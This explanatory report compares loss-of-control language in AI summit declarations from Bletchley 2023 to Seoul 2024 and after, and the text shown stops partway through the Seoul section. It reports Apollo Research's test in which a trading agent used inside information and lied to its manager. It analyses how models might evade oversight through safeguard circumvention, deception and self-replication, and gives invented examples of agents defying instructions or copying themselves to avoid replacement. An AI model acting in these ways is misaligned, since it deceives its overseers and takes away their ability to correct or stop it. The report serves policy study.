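# Loss-of-control language in AI summit declarations, from Bletchley to Paris and after

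## The AI summits and how to read their declarations

The AI summits are a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence at which governments issue joint political texts. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Three more have followed, and Switzerland will host a fifth in June 2027. In the Bletchley text, governments raised the possibility that people could no longer oversee, direct or stop an AI system, which researchers call loss of control. They went into more detail in Seoul six months later, but the Paris text of 2025 and the New Delhi text of 2026 contain nothing on it. "Control language" here means any wording about loss of control itself, systems that evade human oversight, or systems that pursue something other than what people intended.

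### The four summits

The UK convened the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, to discuss frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. Only about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The agreed text is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

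South Korea and the UK co-chaired the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, which produced three texts. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a short Seoul Declaration, with an annex on cooperation in safety science. On the second day, a larger group of ministers agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the only one of the three that contains control language.

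France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, with India as co-chair and, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit*, a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* that the new title reflected a move from an exclusive focus on safety to the adoption of AI. She counted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and thought this larger scale made consensus much harder to reach.

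India then hosted the AI Impact Summit. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives the summit's dates as 16–21 February 2026, and the summit's declaration is dated 19 February. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets the next meeting for 21 and 22 June 2027, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

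| Summit | Host and date | Main agreed text | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | UK (Bletchley Park), 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| AI Seoul Summit | South Korea with the UK, 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU |
| AI Action Summit | France with India (Paris), 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris Statement) | 61 countries and regional blocs |
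| AI Impact Summit | India (New Delhi), 16–21 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and one UN fund |

### What a declaration is

A summit declaration is a joint political text that creates no legal duties. According to *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, a US State Department memorandum, a document's legal force depends on the intent the parties express in its language, whatever its title. In a submission to the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, the US government cited a handbook of treaty practice that lists "shall", "agree" and "undertake" among the words states use when they intend to bind themselves. None of those three words appears in the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement or the New Delhi Declaration. EU officials filed the Paris Statement under the heading "non-binding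 instrument".

People disagree about how much such a text is worth. Human Rights Watch (2019), in a submission on a planned declaration about explosive weapons in towns and cities, argued that political commitments "carry significant weight" because they set standards for states and shape their behaviour. It was arguing as an advocate, since it wanted that declaration to succeed. Swiss members of parliament from every group in the National Council are more sceptical. Swissinfo reported in *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* that they want the Geneva summit to focus on extreme risks and aim for verifiable results rather than non-binding declarations of intent. The two positions are fairly close, because a non-binding text can still put pressure on a government if it contains something that outsiders can check. Many clauses in summit texts contain nothing that outsiders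 can check.

The host government normally supplies the draft, and the other governments then negotiate over it. The EU's papers on the Paris Statement show how it handled its side of this process. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate on 2 December 2024. The Commission brought drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, collected written comments, and submitted a final version on 4 February. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every delegation had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February. For the EU, at least, the wording was settled before the summit opened on 10 February, and a government that still disliked it could do little except decline to sign.

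A declaration's list of endorsers can stay open longer than its wording. Nine days before the date on the New Delhi Declaration, EU delegations received a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which left the number of countries blank and listed the endorsers as "A", "B" and "C". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the finished text came out late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected it.

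Summits also produce documents that states do not sign, and commentators sometimes quote these as if they were declarations. A chair's summary is the host's own account of the discussions. In the Bletchley summary, the UK government reported that participants considered potential harms from "loss of control" particularly pressing. The Bletchley Declaration refers to "issues of control" and never uses the phrase "loss of control", so anyone who attributes that phrase to 28 governments is quoting only the UK's account. On the same day, the UK issued another chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), on behalf of a narrower group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies. China had joined the declaration but was not in that group.

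The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a set of promises by AI organisations, and more organisations had joined by February 2025. In their own declaration, the leaders in Seoul "note" these promises but do not adopt them.

### Loss of control, alignment, misuse and human oversight

No summit declaration defines loss of control, and the ministers in Seoul used the terms "misuse", "misalignment" and "human oversight" without defining them either. An invented household example shows how these terms differ.

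An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by itself, such as sending messages or buying things. Suppose a woman gives an agent access to her email and asks it to draft replies to a week of correspondence, but to send nothing until she has read the drafts. The agent works towards an empty inbox and sends everything. Although nobody meant any harm, this is a failure of alignment, or misalignment. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers or users intend.

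Human oversight is people's ability to monitor a system and intervene in what it does. In the example, oversight fails at first because the messages go out unread, but she notices within the hour and withdraws the agent's access, so she has not lost control. If the agent had instead copied itself to another account, or changed her password so that she could not shut it out, it would have been a loss of control on the scale of one household, because she could have seen what it was doing but not stopped it.

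Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. If a thief steals the woman's login and tells the agent to send false invoices to her contacts, the thief is the source of the harm, even if the agent follows its instructions perfectly.

The distinction matters for policy because the remedies differ. Against misuse, a developer can restrict who gets access and train the system to refuse certain requests. Those measures do little about a system that misbehaves for an honest user. Addressing that risk requires testing what the system does when nobody has asked for anything harmful, and making sure that a person can still interrupt it. The categories overlap, since a malicious person could deliberately release an agent that nobody can stop.

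### Five questions for every text

Declarations differ in length, structure and the number of topics they cover, so searching for a single phrase is a poor way to compare them. It is better to ask the same five questions of each text.

1. Is the risk named? General words such as "safety", "trust" or "security" do not count, since they can cover anything from biased hiring software to stolen data. The wording has to concern people's ability to control a system, or the system's departure from what they intended.
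2. What do the signatories give as the cause? They may blame people who abuse the technology, the behaviour of the systems, poor scientific understanding, or nothing in particular.
3. How grave do they hold it to be? A "challenge" is milder than a "severe risk", and "could" is milder than "will". Some texts name a risk and give no measure of it at all.
4. What action is attached? The possibilities run from none, through further study, to a specific product such as a testing standard or a limit.
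5. Who signed?

Signatory counts need careful reading. "Signed" is shorthand for attending, endorsing or joining, since states do not literally sign these texts, and the totals depend on the text and the date. CSIS gives Seoul 11 signatories, which is right for the leaders' declaration but far too low for the ministers' statement. The New Delhi count began at 88 on 21 February 2026 and reached 91 three days later, when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The official copy from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 names, one of which is a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

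Which governments endorsed a text matters more than how many did. China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts but neither of the Seoul texts. The United States and the UK endorsed every text except the one from Paris. Therefore, only the Bletchley and New Delhi texts have the endorsement of all three, and those two differ greatly on control.

### How the verb sets the strength of a clause

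Nearly every clause in a declaration begins with "we" and a verb, and the verb shows how much the signatories accept or promise. "Note" and "take note of" are the weakest. A government that notes something registers that it exists, without approving it or promising anything. The New Delhi signatories "take note of" a charter, a set of guiding principles and several voluntary platforms. "Recognize" and "acknowledge" are stronger, because the signatories accept that a statement is true. When they "affirm" a statement, they also put their authority behind it. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for the safety of their systems.

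Other verbs concern action. "Encourage" is a request to others, as when the Bletchley signatories encouraged "all relevant actors" to be transparent about their plans for handling harmful capabilities. "Resolve" states the signatories' own intention to act, as when the same governments resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. "Commit" is a promise, and the strongest verb usually found in a text without legal force.

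This order is an informal habit of diplomatic drafting, and a strong verb can have a weak object. In New Delhi governments used "committed" once, in the closing paragraph, where they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". It is hard to imagine what would break that promise. The ministers in Seoul used the weaker verb "plan" for their work on thresholds of severe risk, but their wording is more demanding because they set the next summit as a target date for proposals. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" weaken a clause, because they let each government decide whether action is needed.

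Two invented clauses about AI systems that copy themselves to new computers without permission show how the parts combine. One declaration contains "we note the potential for such systems", and another contains "we resolve to agree limits on such systems by June".

Both clauses name the risk, so the answer to the first question is the same for both. Neither gives a cause or says how serious the risk is, so the stronger-sounding clause is no more informative about how dangerous the signatories think X is. The clauses differ in what they commit governments to do. A government that signed the first clause and then did nothing would have kept its word, since it had only accepted that X might happen. The second clause has an actor ("we"), a product (agreed limits) and a date, so in July a journalist can ask where the limits are. No court could enforce the clause, and the governments might still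 miss the date, but their failure would be public. Changing the wording to "we resolve, as appropriate, to explore limits on X" would remove most of that pressure, even though the verb is the same.

### What a missing phrase can and cannot show

The absence of a phrase from a declaration is evidence of what the signatories agreed to publish, but much weaker evidence of what any one of them believed. A government may regard loss of control as a grave danger and still accept a text that does not mention it, because it preferred to address the matter elsewhere, because another government objected, or because the host wanted a short document on other themes. A government can also sign a warning that it does not take very seriously.

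According to the UK chair's summary, participants at Bletchley discussed "loss of control" in those words, but the declaration they adopted uses the softer phrase "issues of control". A reader could not tell from the declaration alone that participants had used the blunter phrase.

Comparing drafts shows which phrases were removed during the negotiation, but seldom who removed them. The Council of the European Union recorded that the final Paris text had "been revised to reflect the feedback received from the delegations", but not which delegation had asked for what. Explaining why governments dropped control language therefore requires evidence from outside the declarations, such as what officials said at the time and what else their governments were doing.

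## The Bletchley Declaration, November 2023

The governments at the first AI summit published the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, the day the meeting opened. Most of its ten paragraphs concern the benefits of AI, risks in everyday uses such as housing and employment, and international cooperation. The word "control" occurs once in the fourth paragraph, where the signatories describe the dangers of frontier AI, and once in the seventh, where they address the organisations that build it.

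Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the text at the summit. The European countries were France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the UK. Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States joined from the Americas, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda from Africa. The others were Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea. Michael Frank, in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, counted nine countries at the summit, including China, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, three groups of mostly rich countries that already worked on AI policy.

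### The control wording, word by word

In the fourth paragraph, the signatories wrote that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI and in some narrow systems (those built for a specific task) whose capabilities could cause harm. According to the UK government's official copy, they then named two sources of "substantial risks", "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Grammatically, the sentence treats misuse and control as equals, but nearly every word in the control phrase is vaguer than it needed to be.

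The word "unintended" separates loss of control from misuse, so a person who deliberately releases a system that nobody can stop would have to count as a misuser. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper British officials wrote to support the summit, had drawn this line differently. It said that an AI system might act to reduce human control either because it had goals that nobody intended or because a malicious person had told it to.

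"Issues" is about as mild a noun as the drafters could have chosen. An issue of control may be a passing nuisance, whereas a loss of control means people can no longer do something they could do before. The phrase "issues of control" also has no subject or object, so readers have to decide for themselves who should be in control (a user, a developer, a government, people in general) and of what. "Relating to" connects control with alignment without making either the cause of the other.

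"Alignment" is the only technical term in the phrase, and it gives specialists the best clue that the signatories had misbehaving AI systems in mind. The glossary of the British discussion paper defines it as bringing a system's goals and behaviour into line with "human values and intentions". The declaration refers only to intentions and never uses the word "values". The reason may be that China, Saudi Arabia and the United States would presumably find it easier to agree that a machine should do what people intend than to agree on whose values it should have.

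The term "human intent" is also unclear, because people want different things. When a chatbot refuses a user's request because its developer trained it to, it follows the developer's intent but not the user's. The declaration provides no way to decide whether that counts as alignment.

The seventh paragraph repeats the fourth paragraph's language on control in shorter form. The signatories encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". This version omits "unintended" and "alignment", so "issues of control" is hard to understand without the fourth paragraph. "Prevent" is the strongest verb the signatories attached to control anywhere in the declaration, but it describes the purpose of the developers' plans, and the governments set no standard that those plans had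 to meet.

### Two problems under one phrase

Two invented cases show how much the phrase covers. In the first, a tax office uses a frontier model to answer questions from the public, and the model tells people about a deduction that does not exist. Officials switch it off over a weekend, correct it and switch it back on. In the second, a company uses an AI agent to manage its servers. When the engineers decide to replace the agent, it copies itself to an outside account that they cannot reach.

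The Bletchley phrase fits both cases, because each involved a problem of control, an outcome nobody intended, and a system that departed from what people wanted. However, only the engineers lost control in the sense that worries researchers.

British officials used this broad reading themselves. In their discussion paper, they wrote that discrimination by a biased model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", since the system is behaving in a way its developers did not intend. They also wrote that organisations were already deploying misaligned systems, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients.

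A government worried about biased recruitment software could therefore endorse the same words as one worried about an agent that escapes its operators. Neither had to persuade the other, which probably made agreement easier. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary hosted by the University of Southampton, makes the related argument that many countries may find it easier to agree about nebulous long-term risks. Neither argument is based on testimony from a negotiator.

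The phrase is ambiguous, but it cannot reasonably be read as referring only to mistakes such as wrong tax advice, because it appears in a paragraph about the most advanced models, a few lines above a warning of catastrophe.

### Catastrophic harm and human oversight

Three sentences after the control phrase, the signatories warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from "the most significant capabilities of these AI models". They did not refer to loss of control in that sentence, by that or any other name.

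The difference matters because a capability is only what a system can do. Loss of control through a system's own actions also depends on its propensity, meaning what it tends to do. According to the British discussion paper, a system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and capabilities good enough to succeed against people's countermeasures. A model that can write malicious code is dangerous in a criminal's hands whatever its own tendencies, so a warning about capabilities covers misuse completely but loss of control only in part.

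A reader can fairly interpret the warning as including loss of control by matching "deliberate" with misuse and "unintentional" with issues of control, and the drafters quite possibly intended this. But an unintentional catastrophe does not require any loss of control. Engineers at a chemical plant could cause an explosion by following a model's bad advice about a pressure valve while remaining in charge of the model. In the discussion paper, by contrast, British officials reported directly that many experts think loss of control could be "permanent and catastrophic".

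The Bletchley Declaration says only that "these issues" arise in part because the capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". This is an odd explanation of misuse, since a criminal may understand a model's capabilities very well. It is a reasonable but thin explanation of control problems, because it omits how training might produce unintended goals and why companies might hand important decisions to systems they do not fully trust. It also suggests research as the remedy, which is most of what the governments went on to promise.

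Human oversight appears earlier, in the third paragraph, which concerns AI in general. "Appropriate human oversight" is the seventh of ten items in a list that includes fairness, ethics, bias mitigation and data protection. The signatories welcomed the recognition that these matters need attention and affirmed that addressing them was urgent. They did not link oversight to frontier AI or to control. A company could satisfy the call for oversight by having a person review automated loan decisions, which has little to do with whether anyone could stop a highly capable agent.

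### What the signatories agreed to do

The agenda for frontier AI has two parts. First, the governments would identify risks "of shared concern" and build a common scientific understanding of them. Second, they would build "respective risk-based policies", meaning each country would write its own. They mentioned more transparency from developers, ways of measuring and testing models, and more expertise inside governments. Separately, they resolved to support an international research network and looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

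The declaration contains many qualifiers. Governments would collaborate on policy "as appropriate", recognising that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They also resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks.

The signatories relied mainly on developers to do the testing, saying that developers' strong responsibility for safety included "systems for safety testing" and evaluations. They set no limit on any model, named no capability that should make a developer stop, and did not say what should happen if a test went badly. A country could do nothing about loss of control for a year and still say that it was building understanding.

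Other documents from that week contain some of the more practical promises. A smaller group, which did not include China, supported a statement on safety testing. In it, the UK government recorded plans to share evaluation results with countries where a model would be in use, and to develop shared testing standards "in due course". The summit also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report.

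### Where the wording came from

The UK had chosen loss of control as a theme well before the summit. The UK government's scoping paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named two categories of risk for the meeting to focus on. The first was misuse, such as biological attacks and cyber-attacks. The second was loss of control, which the paper connected with advanced systems that people would want to be aligned with their values and intentions. This passage predates the web page's update of 31 October 2023, because it also appears in an earlier copy, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration keeps both categories in the same order and uses "alignment with human intent" where the scoping paper has "aligned with our values and intentions".

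The discussion paper describes two ways people could lose control of AI systems. People might hand over more decisions because the systems are cheaper or better, until taking those decisions back becomes too difficult. Or the systems might "actively seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". Handing over decisions makes it easier for a system to resist control, because a system that already runs something important needs less additional influence.

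The officials called the risk of losing control "hypothetical and hotly disputed", reported that many experts thought its likelihood very low, and wrote that existing capabilities were too weak to pose a significant danger. They were worried about where some early signs might lead. For example, language models could maintain lies in simple deception games, and agents could perform some, but not all, of the tasks involved in autonomous replication and adaptation. This is when an AI system copies itself and adjusts to new conditions without human approval. The paper carries a notice that it does not represent government policy.

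A draft of the declaration used almost the same wording. In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported for Bloomberg on a version dated 16 October that the UK had circulated to other governments. The passages they quoted appear below, beside the final text.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks arise from" them | "Substantial risks may arise from" them |
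| What could go wrong with control | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Source of catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Capabilities that developers should monitor | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
| How to measure models | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
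| How people should build and use AI | AI "must be" human-centric and safe | AI "should be" human-centric and safe |

Every change in the table softens the text, and the change on control removes the most. A reader of the draft could tell what the danger was, because it described a system acting to gain influence at people's expense. The tax office's chatbot would not have fitted that description. The final phrase fits it easily. The draft also ranked misuse and control above the other frontier risks, and the final text has no ranking. (Ministers in Seoul came back to the idea of systems evading human oversight six months later, in more specific language.)

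The word "catastrophic" remained, so not all of the language became weaker. The seventh paragraph's clause about preventing "misuse and issues of control" may even be new, since Bloomberg's quotation from the corresponding passage ends just before the clause would appear. But Milligan and Deutsch may simply have stopped quoting there.

Milligan and Deutsch's report is the only first-hand account cited here of the draft's contents. The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) relied on it. The report gives extracts and was published before the changes, so it does not show why they were made. According to Milligan and Deutsch, officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, which would leave nine days for the revisions. They also reported that the EU wanted the text to fit its own AI legislation, including how that legislation addresses advanced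 systems escaping control. The European Commission is therefore unlikely to have opposed the original sentence, though it may have preferred different wording.

Another government may have objected to the sentence, but the UK could just as well have changed it unprompted, out of scientific caution. Writing that AI systems "may seek" influence attributes goals to them, and the British discussion paper had reported that experts disagreed sharply about this.

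The phrase "loss of control" was already missing from the draft of 16 October, which had "issues of control" instead. British officials used "loss of control" in the scoping paper, the discussion paper and the title of a session in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme*. Either the UK chose the milder noun because it anticipated what other countries would accept, or it changed the noun after an earlier round of comments.

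### China's part

China's invitation was the most disputed on the guest list. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published just before the summit, reported that former prime minister Liz Truss had written to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak urging him to withdraw it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, later judged the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct" and pointed to the joint signatures as the result.

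Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, appeared on stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. According to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, he called for collaboration to reduce the potential unintended harms of frontier models and attended the closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, though nobody publicly acknowledged his attendance at the time. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI.

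None of this shows what China asked for in the text. Wu's theme is consistent with "unintended issues of control", but he spoke after the governments had finished the wording, and a minister who has just endorsed a declaration will naturally use similar language.

There is better evidence that rivalry between states shaped the choice of topics. Frank observed that the summit's discussion of cybersecurity covered only threats from non-state actors, although Washington's main worry was China. He thought it would have been "incongruous" to invite China and then argue with it. Loss of control was an easier topic diplomatically because China and the United States could both endorse a warning about it without accusing each other.

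### What the roundtable chairs wrote

On the first day, delegates split into eight roundtables, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) briefly summarises. Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, chaired the third, which was about loss of control. The session cannot have influenced the wording of the declaration, which came out the same day, but it does show what people at the summit were prepared to discuss when 28 governments did not have to approve each sentence.

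The summary begins by describing the systems of 2023 as "relatively easily controlled", because they needed human prompting, generally failed at planning over time and could do little in the real world. It adds that later models would probably improve on all of these points, and that no one could assume a system with impressive cognitive abilities would make the decisions a person would make.

The summary said that existing models posed no existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would "substantially evade human oversight and control". But it also said there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI if it was misaligned, misused or poorly controlled.

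According to the summary, participants concluded from this that it might be suitable to restrict some frontier development further, or "potentially even" to pause it, while people kept the benefits of existing systems and researchers worked on safety. The declaration contains nothing close to this. The summary adds that such measures would depend on compliance and on whether governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round them. It also states that society should not hand certain decisions to AI systems. Frank's claim that delegates "resolved to define" a set of such decisions overstates the summary, which calls only for "working through" how to avoid overreliance.

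The states' declaration left out the reassurance that existing systems were easy to control, the possible threat to humanity's survival, and the idea of a pause. Both the declaration and the chair's summary call for testing and research. They differ partly because a chair can record that a pause came up without committing anyone to one.

Other roundtables also discussed the subject. The scientists' session called for "non-removable off switches". The summary of the session on company policies, chaired by the British technology secretary Michelle Donelan, states that such policies do not replace the need for governments "to set standards and regulate". Ana Valdivia of the Oxford Internet Institute contrasted this with Sunak's argument that it was premature for the UK to legislate on AI (University of Oxford, 2023).

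### Criticism from two directions

Some critics thought the governments had focused on distant dangers. Amnesty International welcomed the references to rights in its press release *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, but worried that they were "mere lip service" because the signatories did not mention governments' existing obligations under international human rights law. Frank reported a wider complaint from civil society groups that powerful companies had captured the idea of AI safety. Most of the groups in London that week were not invited to the summit and met separately at the British Library. Peta Masters of King's College London similarly worried that leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists (*King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

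US Vice President Kamala Harris took up part of this argument on the summit's first day, although her government had endorsed the declaration. In a speech at the US embassy in London, she said that people often used the phrase "existential threats" for AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety 'Bletchley Declaration'* (2023). Frank quotes her as then asking whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. Even her large-scale examples were things that people might do with AI, not cases of an AI system acting against its operators.

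UK officials had already responded to this in their scoping paper, writing that they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, and that existing bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe were best placed to deal with them. The declaration partly supports this, since its second and third paragraphs cover everyday uses of AI and the signatories called fairness, privacy and bias mitigation "critically important".

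The complaint exaggerates how much the declaration says about loss of control. The text has only two short phrases on control, and much of its fourth paragraph fits misuse that already worried governments. The complaint is stronger as a criticism of priorities, because the signatories mostly welcomed other forums' work on everyday harms and kept the declaration's specific agenda for frontier AI.

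The opposite criticism came from people who worry about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humans against their will. A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the declaration "stops short" of takeover, a possibility many of the forum's users take seriously. The commenter still gave the declaration a "B+", slightly better than expected, and praised the number and importance of the countries behind it.

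That praise includes the usual defence that a mild sentence backed by China and the United States may be worth more than a blunt one without them. Donelan told reporters that the agreement of so many countries was "in itself significant", according to BCS, the British professional body for computing. David Meyer's report for Fortune, *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer* (2023), was cooler, though its headline also called the declaration "a solid start". A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called it a "rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" and pointed out that 193 states had already adopted a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, so on this view getting many countries to agree was not especially new.

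The governments could have named takeover without going beyond the evidence, by keeping the 16 October draft's description of a system that gains influence at people's expense and adding that experts disagreed about how likely it was. A defender could also argue that naming takeover would have claimed too much, because experts at the roundtable on loss of control could not say whether anyone would ever build a system capable of evading human control. But the draft's words "may seek" allow for a great deal of doubt, and the roundtable's summary described the danger and included that doubt openly.

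## The Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement on 22 May 2024, the second day of the AI Seoul Summit. Paragraph 1.4 describes ways an AI system might escape human supervision, and it contains the most specific loss-of-control language in any summit declaration. The statement never uses the word "control", so a search for that word in the summit texts would find the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul statement.

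The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) has 19 numbered paragraphs, six of them on safety. In paragraph 1.1 the ministers called it "imperative" to guard against the full range of AI risks and listed "meaningful human oversight" among the principles of safety, along with privacy and data protection. Like the similar mention at Bletchley, this one concerns oversight of AI in general rather than loss of control in particular.

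In paragraph 1.2, on frontier AI, the ministers recognised that governments have a role in setting up frameworks to manage its risks, and a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. They also acknowledged a role in identifying thresholds at which a model's risk counts as severe without added safeguards. In paragraph 1.5 they reaffirmed that developers have a particular responsibility for safety. In paragraph 1.6 they planned for national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and to work together on testing guidelines.

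The statement's only two examples of severe risk, in paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4, are a model helping someone obtain chemical or biological weapons and a model evading human oversight. Cybersecurity, which the Bletchley signatories had picked out as an area of special concern, is not among them. Loss of control had therefore become more prominent, going from one phrase in a paragraph about many frontier risks in the Bletchley text to one of the two dangers that ministers chose to describe.

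### Three ways to evade human oversight

The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They named three ways a model could do this, introduced by "including through", so the list is not exhaustive.

Safeguard circumvention means that a system gets round the measures meant to limit it. For example, a hospital might let an AI agent reorganise appointments but block it from deleting patient records. The agent would circumvent that safeguard if it found an old administrator's password in a shared folder and used it to delete the records anyway. The same phrase often describes people getting round a model's safeguards in order to misuse it. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), from the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), reports that users could break a chatbot's safeguards immediately with basic prompting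 and get help with a task that had both harmless and harmful uses. Paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul statement refers to circumvention by the model itself, because the sentence is about what the model can do or tends to do.

Manipulation and deception act on a model's overseers rather than on technical barriers. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a model skilled at deception as one that can construct believable false statements, predict how a lie will affect someone, and keep track of what it has to withhold. The paper describes manipulation as getting people to believe things, or to do things they would not otherwise do, including unethical things.

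AISI had shown an example of deception at the Bletchley summit. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, set up a language model as a trading agent for a fictional company. The agent knew that insider trading was illegal. It received messages saying the company might go bankrupt, and then a colleague's inside tip about a merger. It bought the stock 70% of the time, and it frequently lied when its manager asked whether it had inside information. The manager had the formal power to question and stop the agent, but that power is little use if the agent's answers are false. AISI warned that this was a single example in a simulated setting and did not indicate how likely such behaviour was in real use.

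The phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" has a more technical history. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, said that a system is capable of it to the extent that it can do four things without help:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
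- install itself on new machines and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The definition did not require the system to be able to break out of its developer's computers, because it was meant to cover cases in which someone had already leaked or stolen the model. An engineer can switch off one copy, but the concern was that thousands of copies that pay for their own computers could keep running for years, and that it would be very hard to limit what they might do.

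The ministers narrowed this idea by adding that the replication would happen "without explicit human approval or permission". This sensibly excludes the routine case of a company whose software starts extra copies of a model when demand rises. But the ministers did not specify whose approval counts. If a criminal steals a model and tells it to spread, a human has approved the copying, so on a literal reading the phrase does not cover the case. Kinniment and colleagues' definition would include it. The narrower wording does at least keep the third route focused on the system's own behaviour rather than on misuse.

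All three routes involve a system that evades its overseers. In their discussion paper for Bletchley, British officials had described a slower path, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they cannot take them back. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim version of the International AI Safety Report published in the month of the Seoul summit, also covers this path. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2024) wrote there that economic pressure might favour automation despite its bad consequences, and that over-reliance on AI agents would make oversight harder. Paragraph 1.4 does not mention this path, by which a government could gradually lose the ability to run its tax system without AI even if no system evaded oversight.

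### "Capability or propensity"

In both paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4, the ministers "recognize" that severe risks "could be posed" by a property a model might have. Paragraph 1.3 refers to a capability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them, while paragraph 1.4 refers to a "capability or propensity".

The difference follows from who causes the harm. In the weapons paragraph a person supplies the intention, so only the model's capabilities matter. Paragraph 1.4 involves no such person. If a model evades oversight when nobody has told it to, the explanation has to include some tendency of the model's own. The word "propensity" therefore shows that the ministers were not describing another kind of misuse. The World Economic Forum (2025) later made the same distinction in a proposal for limits on AI, which separated harmful uses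 by humans from harmful autonomous behaviour by systems.

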